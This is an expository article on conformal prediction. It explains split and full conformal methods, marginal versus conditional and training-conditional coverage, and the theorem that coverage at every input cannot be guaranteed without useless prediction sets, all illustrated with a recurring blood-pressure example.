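# Marginal and conditional coverage guarantees in conformal prediction

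## How conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average

Conformal prediction turns a predictive model's outputs into sets of answers that contain the true answer with a probability the user chooses. The model can be a linear regression, a neural network or any other rule that maps inputs to predictions. The technique requires examples with known answers, and it assumes that these examples and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. Its guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for every data distribution. It also holds at the actual sample size, whereas many statistical guarantees hold only as the sample size approaches infinity.

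Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the problem with a doctor and a patient. The doctor knows the patient's age, family history and current symptoms, and wants a range for how far a drug will lower the patient's blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg. A model trained on earlier patients predicts a single number, so the doctor needs a way to put a range around it. The patient's details are the input X, and the eventual fall in blood pressure is the answer Y. The range is a *prediction set*, C(X), which is the set of answers that a method outputs for an input and that should contain the true one. *Coverage* is the probability that it does, and miscoverage is one minus coverage. The user picks a tolerable error rate α, and the target coverage is then 1−α. With α = 0.1, the target is 90%.

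A prediction interval that is just wide enough to cover 90% of a model's errors on its training data tends to be too narrow for new data, since a model usually fits the examples it learned from better than new ones. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that such intervals "can grossly undercover" unless the model is accurate. The textbook intervals for linear regression have a different weakness, because they rely on the linear model being correct.

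### Split conformal prediction

The version that practitioners use most often holds n labelled examples out of training and uses them only to compute a threshold. These examples form the *calibration set*. The threshold applies to a *score* s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse a candidate answer y fits the model's prediction for an input x. When the answer is a number, the simplest choice is the residual score |y − f(x)|, the distance between y and the model's prediction f(x).

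The procedure then has four steps.

1. Train a model on the training examples and fix the score function s.
2. Compute the score Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) of each of the n calibration examples, using their true answers.
3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input Xₙ₊₁, output every answer y whose score s(Xₙ₊₁, y) is no higher than q.

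Suppose the doctor has 19 past patients in the calibration set and sets α = 0.1. Then (1 − 0.1)(19 + 1) = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 2.5 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12.5 mmHg for the new patient, the answers scoring no higher than the threshold run from 10 to 15 mmHg. For another patient with a predicted fall of 8 mmHg, the interval runs from 5.5 to 10.5 mmHg.

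Both intervals are 5 mmHg wide because the residual score gives every interval the same width. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes several scores that give sets of other shapes. Dividing the residual by an estimate of how noisy the answer is at x produces wider intervals where the estimated noise is larger. Another score measures how far y lies outside the interval between a model's estimates of a low and a high quantile of the answer. Calibration then stretches or shrinks that interval by the same amount at each end. For classification, where the answer is one of a finite list of labels, the score can be minus the probability that the model gives the label. With a threshold of −0.07, the prediction set contains every label with an estimated probability of at least 7%. All of these scores give the same coverage guarantee,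 but some produce more useful sets than others, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof relies on *exchangeability*. Examples Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable when reordering them does not change their joint distribution, meaning that (Z₁, …, Zₘ) has the same distribution as (Z_π(1), …, Z_π(m)) for every permutation π of 1, …, m. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable examples need not be independent. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, shows this with independent draws that all have the same random quantity added to them. In the clinic, this would happen if one faulty gauge added the same error to all twenty readings. The readings would depend on each other, but the order of the patients would not matter. Exchangeable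 examples must each have the same distribution. Exchangeability therefore fails, and the guarantee no longer holds, if the new patient comes from a population that responds differently to the drug, or if the drug loses its effect over the years and the calibration patients are the early ones.

We assume that the 19 calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable. The score function depends only on the training data, so it is fixed before these twenty patients come in. Applying a fixed function to exchangeable examples gives exchangeable scores S₁, …, S₂₀. The score S₂₀ belongs to the new patient's true answer. The doctor cannot compute it because the answer is unknown, but the argument depends only on its position among the other scores.

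We first assume that no two scores are equal. All orderings of the twenty scores are equally likely, so the rank of S₂₀, counting from the smallest, is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when S₂₀ is no higher than the 18th smallest of the other nineteen scores. That means at most 17 of them lie below it, so its rank among all twenty is 18 or less. The probability of this is 18/20, which is the 90% the doctor wanted.

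For general n and α the same argument gives a coverage of exactly

⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ / (n+1).

Rounding a number up adds at least zero and less than one to it, so the coverage is at least 1−α and at most 1−α+1/(n+1). With 999 calibration examples, the excess over 1−α is at most 0.1 percentage points. Lei and colleagues attribute the lower bound to Vovk and present the upper bound as new. They write the excess for the split method as 2/(n+2) because their n counts the training and calibration halves together. The calibration half then has n/2 examples, and replacing n with n/2 in 1/(n+1) gives 2/(n+2).

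The formula uses n+1 because the new example is ranked together with the n calibration examples. With ten calibration examples, a threshold at the ninth smallest score would cover 90% of the calibration set, but the new score would fall at or below it with probability only 9/11, about 82%. The formula gives (0.9)(11) = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the threshold is the tenth smallest score and the coverage is 10/11, about 91%.

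The lower bound still holds when scores are tied. If ties are broken at random, the rank of the new score is uniform again. Whenever that rank is at most k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, fewer than k calibration scores lie strictly below the new one, so the true answer is in the set. However, ties can raise coverage well above the target. If every answer gets the same score, the threshold equals that score and the set contains every answer. The upper bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove for the general case therefore has an extra term, the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores.

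There is also a way to read the procedure as a series of hypothesis tests, one for each candidate answer. The hypothesis is that the new input, paired with the candidate y, is exchangeable with the calibration examples. Its p-value is

p(y) = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as large as s(Xₙ₊₁, y)) / (n+1),

and the prediction set consists of the answers with p(y) > α. With 19 calibration patients and α = 0.1, a proposed fall in blood pressure drops out of the set when at most one past patient has a score that high. The true answer satisfies the hypothesis, and a valid test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α.

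### What a bad model costs, and how many examples calibration needs

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. A model that ignored the patient's details and predicted a fall of 12 mmHg for everyone would still reach 90% coverage. But its errors on the calibration patients would be larger, which would raise the threshold and widen the intervals. If the threshold were 9 mmHg, for example, every patient's interval would run from 3 to 21 mmHg.

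A better model generally gives shorter intervals, since the threshold is a quantile of its errors. Lei and colleagues compare these intervals with the ideal ones that could be built by knowing the true average answer at every input and the distribution of the noise around it. The split conformal interval converges to the ideal one as the data grow if the model's predictions converge to the true averages and the noise does not depend on the input and has a symmetric density that decreases away from its centre. The density must also meet a mild further condition. These assumptions are needed only for the result about length, not for the coverage guarantee.

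The coverage guarantee requires the score function to be fixed before calibration begins. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a user who calibrates two trained models and keeps the one with the smaller average squared error on the calibration set. The guarantee held for each model's intervals separately, but it no longer holds for those of the selected model, because the selection favours a model that happens to do well on the calibration examples and does not use the new example. The user can avoid this problem by comparing the models on training data or on a third set of examples.

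The calibration set also has to be large enough to give a finite threshold. When (1−α)(n+1) is greater than n, or equivalently when n is below 1/α − 1, step 3 requires the (n+1)-th smallest of n scores, which does not exist. By convention, the threshold is then infinity, and the prediction set contains every possible answer. A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration examples for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With 19 patients, the smallest α that gives the doctor a finite threshold is 0.05, and that threshold is the largest of the 19 scores.

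With eight calibration examples, none of the calibration scores is a high enough threshold to guarantee 90% coverage. If there are no ties, the new score is the largest of the nine with probability 1/9, or about 11%, so even a threshold set at the highest calibration score would miss more often than α = 0.1 permits. An infinite threshold guarantees coverage, but the resulting prediction set is of no use to the patient.

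### Full conformal prediction and the origins of the method

*Full conformal prediction* trains on all the data instead of splitting it. For each candidate answer, it adds the new input with that answer to the data, retrains the model on all n+1 examples, and keeps the candidate if its score ranks low enough among the n+1 scores. It has the same guarantee as long as the order of the examples does not affect training, but it requires retraining the model for every candidate.

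Conformal prediction began with a method that tries out candidate labels. In *Learning by Transduction* (1998), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik sought a measure of confidence for the predictions of the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a usually small number of the training points, called support vectors. Their method gives the new point each of two possible labels in turn and counts the support vectors each time. Under the correct label, the new point is no more likely than any other to be a support vector, so if it is one when few points are, that is evidence against the label. In a test on telling handwritten 2s from 7s, with 800 training examples and 100 new ones, their algorithm made five errors and left one case undecided, while the ordinary support vector machine made one error. They therefore also showed how to attach the confidence measure to the ordinary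 machine's predictions.

In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*. They noted that existing methods of this kind were often computationally inefficient, so they replaced reasoning anew about each case with a rule learned once. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published the first book on the subject, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, in 2005.

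### What the probability averages over

The guarantee of both versions is *marginal coverage*:

P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) ) ≥ 1 − α.

In this formula for the split method, the n calibration examples (both inputs and answers), the new input Xₙ₊₁ and the new answer Yₙ₊₁ are all random. The calibration examples determine the threshold. The new answer can vary even between patients whose recorded details are identical. The proof held the trained model fixed, so the bound is true for each trained model separately. It is therefore also true on average over the training data and over any random division of the data into training and calibration parts. Full conformal prediction has no separate training set, so the average is over all the data that go into the model.

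The 90% refers to many repetitions of the same experiment. In each repetition, the doctor draws 19 new calibration patients, computes a threshold from them, draws a twentieth patient, and checks whether the drop in that patient's blood pressure is inside the interval. Over many repetitions, at least 90% of the intervals will contain the true value. The twentieth patient is different each time, and coverage may be higher for some kinds of patient than for others.

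## What the average hides, and what coverage can be conditioned on

A method with 90% marginal coverage can fail the same patients every time. Barber's *Distribution-free inference* gives the extreme case, in which the intervals always contain the true answer for 90% of patients and never contain it for the other 10%. The average coverage is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%, so the marginal guarantee still holds.

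Split conformal prediction can achieve 90% coverage overall while missing every patient in a subgroup. Suppose that a model predicts a drug's effect on blood pressure, and that 8% of patients are over eighty. The model overestimates the effect on them by about 20 mmHg, while its errors for everyone else stay below 5 mmHg. If the score is the absolute error, about 8% of the scores in a large calibration set are near 20 and the rest are below 5. The threshold for 90% coverage is then below 5, so no patient over eighty gets an interval that contains the true effect. Coverage among the younger patients is about 0.90/0.92, or 98%, which keeps overall coverage at 90%.

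The differences are milder in real data. Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, applied split conformal prediction to a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. He trained on 2,602 messages, calibrated on 999 and tested on 1,000, repeating the experiment with eight random splits. The average error rate was 5.75% overall, but 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. It was also higher for messages with few dollar signs (6.70%) than for those with many (2.86%).

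### Two levels of noise

Coverage can be uneven even when the model's predictions are as good as possible. Suppose that the model predicts each patient's average response exactly and that the actual fall in blood pressure follows a normal distribution around this average. For half of the patients, whom we call steady, the standard deviation is 1 mmHg. For the other half, the variable patients, it is 3 mmHg. With the residual score and a large calibration set, the common half-width h settles near the solution of

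½ [2Φ(h) − 1] + ½ [2Φ(h/3) − 1] = 0.9,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The solution is about 3.85 mmHg. For steady patients this is 3.85 standard deviations, which gives a coverage of 99.99%. For variable patients it is only 1.28 standard deviations, and their coverage is 80%.

Separate half-widths of 1.64 and 4.93 mmHg would give each half exactly 90% coverage. Their average is 3.29 mmHg, so the common interval is also longer than the separate intervals are on average. Dividing each residual by its correct standard deviation would produce these half-widths, but in practice the user has to estimate the standard deviation.

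### What a guarantee can hold fixed

Vovk classifies coverage guarantees by whether they hold fixed the data (the training and calibration examples together), the input, and the label (the answer). This gives eight notions of coverage, one for each combination, including the one that holds nothing fixed.

| Held fixed | Still averaged over |
|---|---|
| Nothing (marginal coverage) | Data, input and answer |
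| Data | Input and answer |
| Input | Data and answer |
| Answer | Data and input |
| Data and input | Answer |
| Data and answer | Input |
| Input and answer | Data |
| Data, input and answer | Nothing |

A guarantee that conditions on more variables implies any guarantee that conditions on only some of them. For example, if coverage is at least 90% at every input, then its average over inputs is also at least 90%. The converse is false, as the example of patients over eighty shows.

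A guarantee conditional on just one of the three does not imply a guarantee conditional on just one of the others. Suppose that 5% of the patients with a certain record have a rare disease, and that the prediction set for this record always leaves out only that disease. Coverage is then 95% for patients with this record, but zero for those among them who have the disease. In classification, a user can fix this kind of failure by calibrating each label separately, which is one of the methods for groups.

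The most demanding combinations of conditions are of little practical use. If coverage is conditioned on both the input and the answer, every answer that can occur at an input must appear in its prediction set with probability at least 1−α. At α = 0.1, the set must then contain on average at least 90% of the labels possible at that input. If coverage is also conditioned on the data, nothing random remains, so the set either contains the answer or does not.

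A patient who wants to know how reliable the interval is for someone with the same record is asking about *conditional coverage*, which fixes the input:

P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ = x ) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

"Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. Vovk calls this property object-conditional validity and requires it to hold for every data distribution. When each individual input has probability zero, no method can meet this requirement and still produce useful prediction sets.

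Even this formula averages over the calibration data. A conditional coverage of 90% at x may mean that every calibration set gives an interval that covers 90% of the patients with record x, or that nine sets in ten give an interval that covers all of these patients and the tenth gives one that covers none. The doctor has already drawn a calibration set, so the coverage that matters for the patient is the one with both the data D and the input fixed: P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(x) | Xₙ₊₁ = x, D ).

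### Training-conditional coverage

Coverage with only the data fixed is much easier to control. Once the doctor has computed a threshold, the *training-conditional coverage* is the share of all future patients whose true answers will fall inside their intervals. It varies from one calibration set to another, and its mean is the marginal coverage.

For split conformal prediction with independent draws and no ties, the distribution of the training-conditional coverage has an exact form. Let F(s) be the probability that a new score is at most s. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, with k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, and the coverage is F evaluated at this threshold. Applying F to the calibration scores gives n independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of these, so it follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. When α(n+1) is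 a whole number, the mean is exactly 1−α and the variance is α(1−α)/(n+2). Vovk traces this result to the theory of tolerance regions that statisticians developed in the 1940s.

For the doctor with 19 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the distribution is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. About 42% of such doctors would get coverage below 90%, and about 8% would get coverage below 80%. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, the distribution is Beta(950, 50). Its standard deviation is 0.7 points, and 90% of calibration sets give coverage between 93.8% and 96.1%. A larger calibration set narrows the spread, but Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that with continuous scores, coverage is below the target about half the time even when the calibration set is large.

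Vovk therefore states the guarantee with two parameters. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, miscoverage is at most E. To see when this is true, consider the score that a new example exceeds with probability E. Miscoverage is above E only if the threshold lies below this score, and that requires at most ⌊α(n+1) − 1⌋ of the n calibration scores to reach it. Each one reaches it independently with probability E, so their number has a binomial distribution. The guarantee holds whenever

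P( Bin(n, E) ≤ ⌊α(n+1) − 1⌋ ) ≤ δ.

Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its mean, shows that the left side is at most exp(−2n(E−α)²). It is therefore enough that

E ≥ α + √( −ln δ / (2n) ).

With n = 999 and α = δ = 0.05, the simple formula gives E = 0.089 and the binomial condition gives about 0.062. The binomial condition therefore guarantees coverage of at least 93.8% for at least 95% of calibration sets, whereas the simple formula guarantees only 91.1%.

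A user who wants 95% coverage from at least 95% of calibration sets can raise the threshold in advance. Ordinary split conformal prediction takes the 950th smallest of the 999 scores. The binomial condition requires the 961st and the simple formula the 989th, which can make the prediction sets much larger. The simple formula also requires at least 600 calibration examples for this guarantee, while the binomial condition requires only 59. With exactly 59, the threshold is the largest score.

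Vovk's spam experiment gives a rough check on the theory. Overall error rates in the eight runs ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. The choice of calibration set and the choice of 1,000 test messages each contribute a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, or about 1 point combined. The 7.7% rate is therefore higher than one would expect from eight runs. Vovk notes that other random splits usually produced fewer errors.

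These results need independent examples, while marginal coverage needs only exchangeable ones. If a population consists of exactly twenty patients who arrive in random order, they are exchangeable, and the interval for the last one has 90% marginal coverage. But the first nineteen determine who the last one will be, so conditional on their data, the coverage is either 0 or 1.

Later formulas improve on the simple one when α is small. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that a yes-or-no outcome can have, which is 1/4, while an outcome with probability α has variance α(1−α). Vovk's paper already contains a bound that uses this, and it gives E = 0.073 in the example. Pournaderi credits a sharper one to Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*. With L = ln(1/δ), it is

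E = α + 4L/(3n) + √( (4L/(3n))² + 2α(1−α)L/n ),

or 0.071 in the example. The binomial condition is still tighter, but it no longer applies when calibration examples carry unequal weights. Pournaderi treats this case, which arises when inputs occur with different frequencies in the calibration and test populations. In his running example, one subgroup is about 21 times as common in the test population. A bound based on the largest ratio treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is, whereas the leading term of his bound reduces it only by a factor of about 5. He also proves that some variation is unavoidable. For any rule that sets a threshold from n calibration examples, there is a score distribution for which coverage misses its target by an amount of order √(α(1−α)/n).

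### Why full conformal prediction lacks this guarantee

Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, proved that nothing similar to Vovk's bound can hold in general for full conformal prediction. They show that for any distribution whose inputs have no atoms (single inputs with positive probability), some training algorithm makes miscoverage at least 1 − 1/n² with probability at least

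α − 6√( ln n / n ).

For large n, a fraction of nearly α of the training sets then produces intervals that almost never contain the true value. The marginal guarantee still holds because the other training sets give nearly complete coverage.

The construction sorts inputs into M equally likely classes, numbered from 0 to M−1. To make a prediction at an input, the algorithm adds up the class numbers of all its training examples, subtracts that input's class number, and takes the result modulo M. It predicts an enormous value if the remainder is among roughly the first αM values, and zero otherwise. Full conformal prediction includes the new input in the training data, so the new input's class number cancels out. Its remainder therefore depends only on the n earlier examples and, with probability close to α, falls in the range that triggers the enormous prediction. When this happens, the algorithm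 predicts the enormous value for every new input. It still predicts zero for most of the earlier examples, which keeps their scores ordinary and the threshold low. The resulting intervals contain only values that are far too large.

Bian and Barber call such algorithms extremely unrealistic. The bound is also uninformative at moderate sample sizes. With α = 0.1, it is positive only when there are at least about 38,000 examples. With a million examples, it implies that at least 7.8% of training sets give almost no coverage.

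Their simulation uses a more ordinary algorithm, linear regression with a very small penalty on the coefficients, trained on 500 examples with a target miscoverage of 10%. With 125, 250 or 1,000 input variables, the miscoverage of full conformal prediction was close to 10% in most trials. With 500 variables, about as many as there were examples, the fitted model changed greatly from one training set to another, and miscoverage was well above 10% in a large fraction of trials. The split method stayed close to 10% throughout. Its calibration scores are independent of each other given the trained model, while in full conformal prediction each example influences the model that scores all the others.

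Bian and Barber found the same weakness in the jackknife+, a method that trains n models, each with a different example left out. A variant called CV+ leaves out groups of examples instead. If the groups are large, CV+ has a training-conditional guarantee, but with miscoverage near 2α rather than α. Bian and Barber left open whether full conformal prediction would have such a guarantee if removing one example changed the algorithm's predictions only slightly.

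None of these results concerns a particular input. In the example with two noise levels, a larger calibration set brings the half-width closer to 3.85 mmHg and the training-conditional coverage closer to 90%, but coverage for variable patients stays at 80% however many examples the doctor collects.

### How many inputs can have poor coverage

Marginal coverage does limit how common badly covered inputs can be. Suppose that miscoverage is at least t for a share r of the inputs, counted by how often they occur. These inputs alone contribute at least r × t to the average miscoverage. The average is at most α, so

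r ≤ α / t.

By Markov's inequality with α = 0.05 and t = 0.5, at most 10% of inputs can have a miscoverage of 50% or more.

Marginal coverage alone cannot give a better bound. In Barber's example, α = 0.1 and t = 1 give a limit of 10%, which is exactly the share of individuals with no coverage. With two noise levels, t = 0.2 gives a limit of 50%, and half of the patients have a miscoverage of almost exactly 20%. The inequality does not identify the badly covered inputs, so the doctor cannot tell whether a given patient is one of them. Choosing a smaller α can make such inputs rarer. Limiting inputs with a miscoverage of 50% or more to 1% of the population requires α = 0.005, at least 199 calibration examples and larger prediction sets.

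*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) combines the same inequality with Vovk's bound to get a result for a fixed calibration set. For n = 999 and α = 0.05, miscoverage is at most 8.9% for at least 95% of calibration sets. With any of these sets, at most 0.089/0.5, or about 18%, of inputs have a miscoverage of 50% or more. Using the binomial condition in place of Vovk's bound lowers this to about 12%.

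Colombo's main refinement uses the variance V of conditional coverage across inputs. By Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided bound based on the mean and the variance, conditional coverage is at least

1 − α − √( V(1−δ)/δ )

for a share of at least 1−δ of the inputs. In the example with two noise levels, V is about 0.01. The formula then shows that at least 90% of patients have a coverage of 60% or more, while Markov's inequality gives no positive lower limit for that share of patients. If V is unknown, Colombo replaces it with its largest possible value, α(1−α). The result holds for every distribution, but it is never better than Markov's inequality. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, it guarantees a coverage of 30% where Markov's inequality guarantees 50%.

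The improvement therefore depends on knowing that V is small. Colombo estimates conditional coverage at an input from the share of its nearest neighbours whose prediction sets contain their true answers. On four datasets with α = 0.05, the estimates of V were between 0.007 and 0.015. But the theorem that turns such an estimate into a guarantee requires a known bound on the estimator's error at every input, and Colombo acknowledges that finite data cannot provide one without further assumptions. His plotted bounds treat the estimator as exact and omit the correction for sampling error. With 1,000 evaluation examples and 95% confidence, that correction adds about 0.13 to V, which is enough to push the guaranteed coverage below zero when δ = 0.1. Reducing the correction to 0.01 would take about 166,000 examples.

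## Why coverage at every input cannot be guaranteed

A larger calibration set does not equalize coverage between steady and variable patients, so a doctor might look for a method with conditional coverage of at least 1−α for every data distribution. Such methods exist, but their prediction sets are almost always too large to be useful unless the patient's exact record has a positive probability of occurring.

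### The theorem

Vovk proved the result in this form, as a version of a lemma from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). Suppose that the n available examples and the new one are independent draws from a distribution P, and that a method has conditional coverage 1−α whatever P is. Then for every P, and for almost every input x that is not an atom of P, the following holds.

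- If the answer is a number, P( C(x) has infinite length ) ≥ 1 − α.
- If the answer is one of finitely many labels, P( y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − α for every label y.

The probabilities are over the n examples. Length means total length, since a prediction set can consist of several intervals. Vovk also assumes that the inputs belong to a separable metric space, a technical condition that ordinary lists of numbers satisfy.

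For a doctor who wants 90% coverage for every patient, at least nine data sets in ten therefore give a prediction set of infinite length. In classification, adding up the inclusion probabilities of the K labels gives an expected set size of at least (1−α)K. With 100 possible diagnoses and α = 0.1, the set contains at least 90 of them on average. This is true even if all patients with similar symptoms have the same disease, because a method that must work for every distribution has to give sets this large even for the simplest ones.

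Barber and colleagues restate the theorem for numerical answers as a claim that the prediction set has infinite expected length at almost every non-atomic input. This is weaker, since a set that is infinite for only one data set in a hundred also has infinite expected length. Lei and Wasserman's original conclusion is stronger than Vovk's, because it states that the largest length in ever smaller neighbourhoods of x is infinite with probability one. However, their proof assumes that coverage holds for the sample actually drawn. When coverage is averaged over samples, as it is here, the correct probability is 1−α.

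### What a sample cannot reveal

Suppose the doctor has 1,000 examples, and consider the patients whose measurements are all very close to the new patient's. If they make up 0.00001 of the population, the probability that none of them is among the examples is (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 99%. Such a group exists around almost every input that is not an atom (a single value with positive probability), because the probability of a neighbourhood around it shrinks to zero as the neighbourhood gets smaller.

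Now suppose a method has 90% conditional coverage for every distribution and, with 20% of data sets, outputs an interval at most 10 mmHg wide for patients in this group. We compare the actual population with an altered one that is identical except that the drug's effect on this small group is spread evenly between −10,000 and 10,000 mmHg. These values are medically absurd, but the guarantee must hold for every distribution, including this one.

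About 99% of data sets from either population contain nobody from the group, and the method cannot tell from such a data set which population it came from. The method must therefore still output a short interval for at least 19% of data sets from the altered population. A short interval contains the true answer with probability at most 10/20,000, so miscoverage in the group is almost 19%. This exceeds the permitted 10%, so the method did not have the assumed guarantee.

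The short intervals may be correct for the actual population. The theorem does not imply that any particular patient is badly covered, or that a method with short intervals fails at most inputs. If the noise has the same distribution for every patient and the model predicts the average response at each input exactly, ordinary split conformal prediction with a large calibration set comes close to 90% coverage at every input. But this coverage cannot be guaranteed for every distribution, because the same data could have come from a population in which some patients respond quite differently.

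### The proof

The general proof for numerical answers replaces these figures with arbitrary constants.

1. Suppose that the theorem is false for some distribution P. Then there is a set of non-atomic inputs, with positive total probability, at each of which C(x) has finite length with probability greater than α.
2. Restrict attention to a subset E on which the same constants work for every input. We want numbers c and δ > 0 such that C(x) has length at most c with probability at least α + δ for every x in E. To find them, try c = k and δ = 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each input from step 1 qualifies for some k, so for at least one k the qualifying inputs have positive probability.
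3. Shrink E until its probability p is still positive but satisfies 1 − (1−p)ⁿ ≤ δ/2. This is possible because E contains no atoms. A single atom would put a lower limit on p.
4. Define a new distribution Q. Inputs occur exactly as often as under P, and answers outside E have the same distribution as before. For every input in E, the answer is now uniform between −L and L.
5. Draw a sample from P and one from Q together, using the same inputs, and the same answers wherever the input is outside E. The two samples differ only if some input falls in E, which happens with probability at most δ/2. Under Q, the length of C(x) is therefore at most c with probability at least α + δ/2 for every x in E.
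6. A set of length at most c contains a uniform answer with probability at most c/(2L). Miscoverage at x under Q is therefore at least (α + δ/2)(1 − c/(2L)), which is greater than α once L is large enough. Since E has positive probability, the method does not have conditional coverage 1−α under Q, which contradicts the assumption.

For classification, suppose some label y is in C(x) with probability at most 1−α−δ for every x in E. Step 4 then assigns the label y to every input in E. The sample is unchanged with probability at least 1−δ/2, so C(x) contains y with probability at most 1−α−δ/2 for every x in E. Since y is now the only possible label in E, coverage there is below 1−α.

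If P has no atoms, the conclusion extends from almost every input to every input. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that, in this case, the set C(x) at any x contains any answer y with probability at least 1−α. We can show this by mixing P with a tiny probability η of drawing exactly the pair (x, y). Under the mixture, x is an atom whose answer is always y, so conditional coverage requires C(x) to contain y with probability at least 1−α. A sample of n points from the mixture includes no copy of the added pair with probability (1−η)ⁿ, which approaches one as η approaches zero, so the same lower bound holds under P.

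Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) derive the result from the theory of tests in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. A prediction set consists of the answers that some test does not reject, so a small set requires a test that rejects most wrong answers. Their argument requires coverage at every input in the support of the distribution, with no exceptions even on a set of probability zero. They can therefore change the answers at a single non-atomic input x₀, which has probability zero of appearing in the training data, without changing the distribution of those data. Suppose that the altered answer at x₀ is uniform over all possible values. A valid test can reject it with probability at most α, and the training data cannot show that it does not come from the original distribution.

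This version also applies when answers have a limited range. If the set of possible answers has length R, the expected length of the prediction set at x₀ is at least (1−α)R. Suppose the drug is certain to lower blood pressure by between 0 and 60 mmHg. A method with 90% coverage for every patient would still output sets with an average length of at least 54 mmHg, which is too wide to be informative.

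### A method that attains the bound

Vovk gives an example showing that the probability 1−α in the theorem cannot be any larger. The method in the example ignores both the data and the input and tosses a biased coin. With probability 1−α it outputs the set of all possible answers, and otherwise it outputs the empty set. Its coverage at every input is therefore exactly 1−α. In regression, its sets have infinite length with probability exactly 1−α, and in classification they contain each label with the same probability.

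With α = 0.1, a doctor using this method would give nine patients in ten a range that includes every possible outcome, and give the tenth an empty range. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that no method with distribution-free conditional coverage has a smaller expected set size at a non-atomic input. Better models and more data do not change this.

### What each premise contributes

The theorem assumes that coverage holds for every distribution, at a fixed sample size and at almost every input, and its conclusion applies only to inputs that are not atoms. Relaxing one of these conditions makes useful prediction sets possible, though each relaxation has a drawback.

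A user who is willing to assume a form for the distribution can have exact coverage at every input. Vovk cites a construction by McCullagh and colleagues for the Gaussian linear model, in which answers are normally distributed around a linear function of the input with the same variance everywhere. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the textbook interval for this model already has the property. For an input x with d components, it is

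xᵀβ̂ ± t σ̂ √( 1 + xᵀ(𝐗ᵀ𝐗)⁻¹x ),

where 𝐗 is the matrix of training inputs, β̂ contains the least-squares coefficients, σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise, and t is the 1−α/2 quantile of Student's t distribution with n−d degrees of freedom. The prediction error divided by its estimated standard deviation has this t distribution whatever the inputs are, so coverage is exactly 1−α at each x.

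This works because the assumed model links all inputs to one another. Even patients who are nothing like the new one help determine the coefficients and the noise level, which the model then uses at x. If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies. For the steady and variable patients, whose noise has standard deviations of 1 and 3 mmHg, a linear model with constant variance would estimate a common standard deviation of about 2.24 mmHg from a large sample. Its 90% interval would then cover only about 78% of the variable patients, even if their average responses were exactly linear.

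The theorem holds even if we know how often each input occurs, because the altered distribution Q in the proof has the same input distribution as P and differs only in how answers depend on inputs. It would therefore still hold if the doctor had the records of every patient in the country but knew the outcomes of only 1,000.

Conditional coverage can be guaranteed in the limit rather than at a fixed sample size. Lei and Wasserman construct prediction sets whose largest shortfall in conditional coverage at any input converges to zero as n grows. They assume, among other things, that the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input, which rules out small groups that behave quite unlike their neighbours. The doctor cannot learn from this result how close coverage is to 90% with 1,000 examples. Without such assumptions, the theorem applies at every finite n, so collecting more data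 does not make the sets useful.

The restriction to non-atomic inputs is also essential. Vovk notes that if an input x has positive probability, the user can calibrate with only the examples whose input is exactly x. The usual argument then gives coverage 1−α at x. At α = 0.1, a finite threshold requires at least nine such examples. If x occurs once in a thousand cases, the doctor would need about 14,400 calibration examples for a 95% chance of having nine with this input.

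The last possibility is to require coverage over sets of inputs rather than at each one. Lei and Wasserman observe that a region with positive probability can produce repeated observations, which a single non-atomic input cannot. Marginal coverage is the extreme case, where all inputs form one region. The choice of regions matters because requiring coverage in every group above some minimum size meets a similar obstacle.

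### Conditional probabilities, medians and means

A probability is sometimes more useful than a prediction set. If a treatment succeeds in 60% of patients with a given record, the only set that contains the outcome for these patients with at least 90% probability is {success, failure}, so a user would learn more from the 60% itself. Many predictors output an estimate of this probability, and a user might want an interval around the estimate that is guaranteed to contain the true probability.

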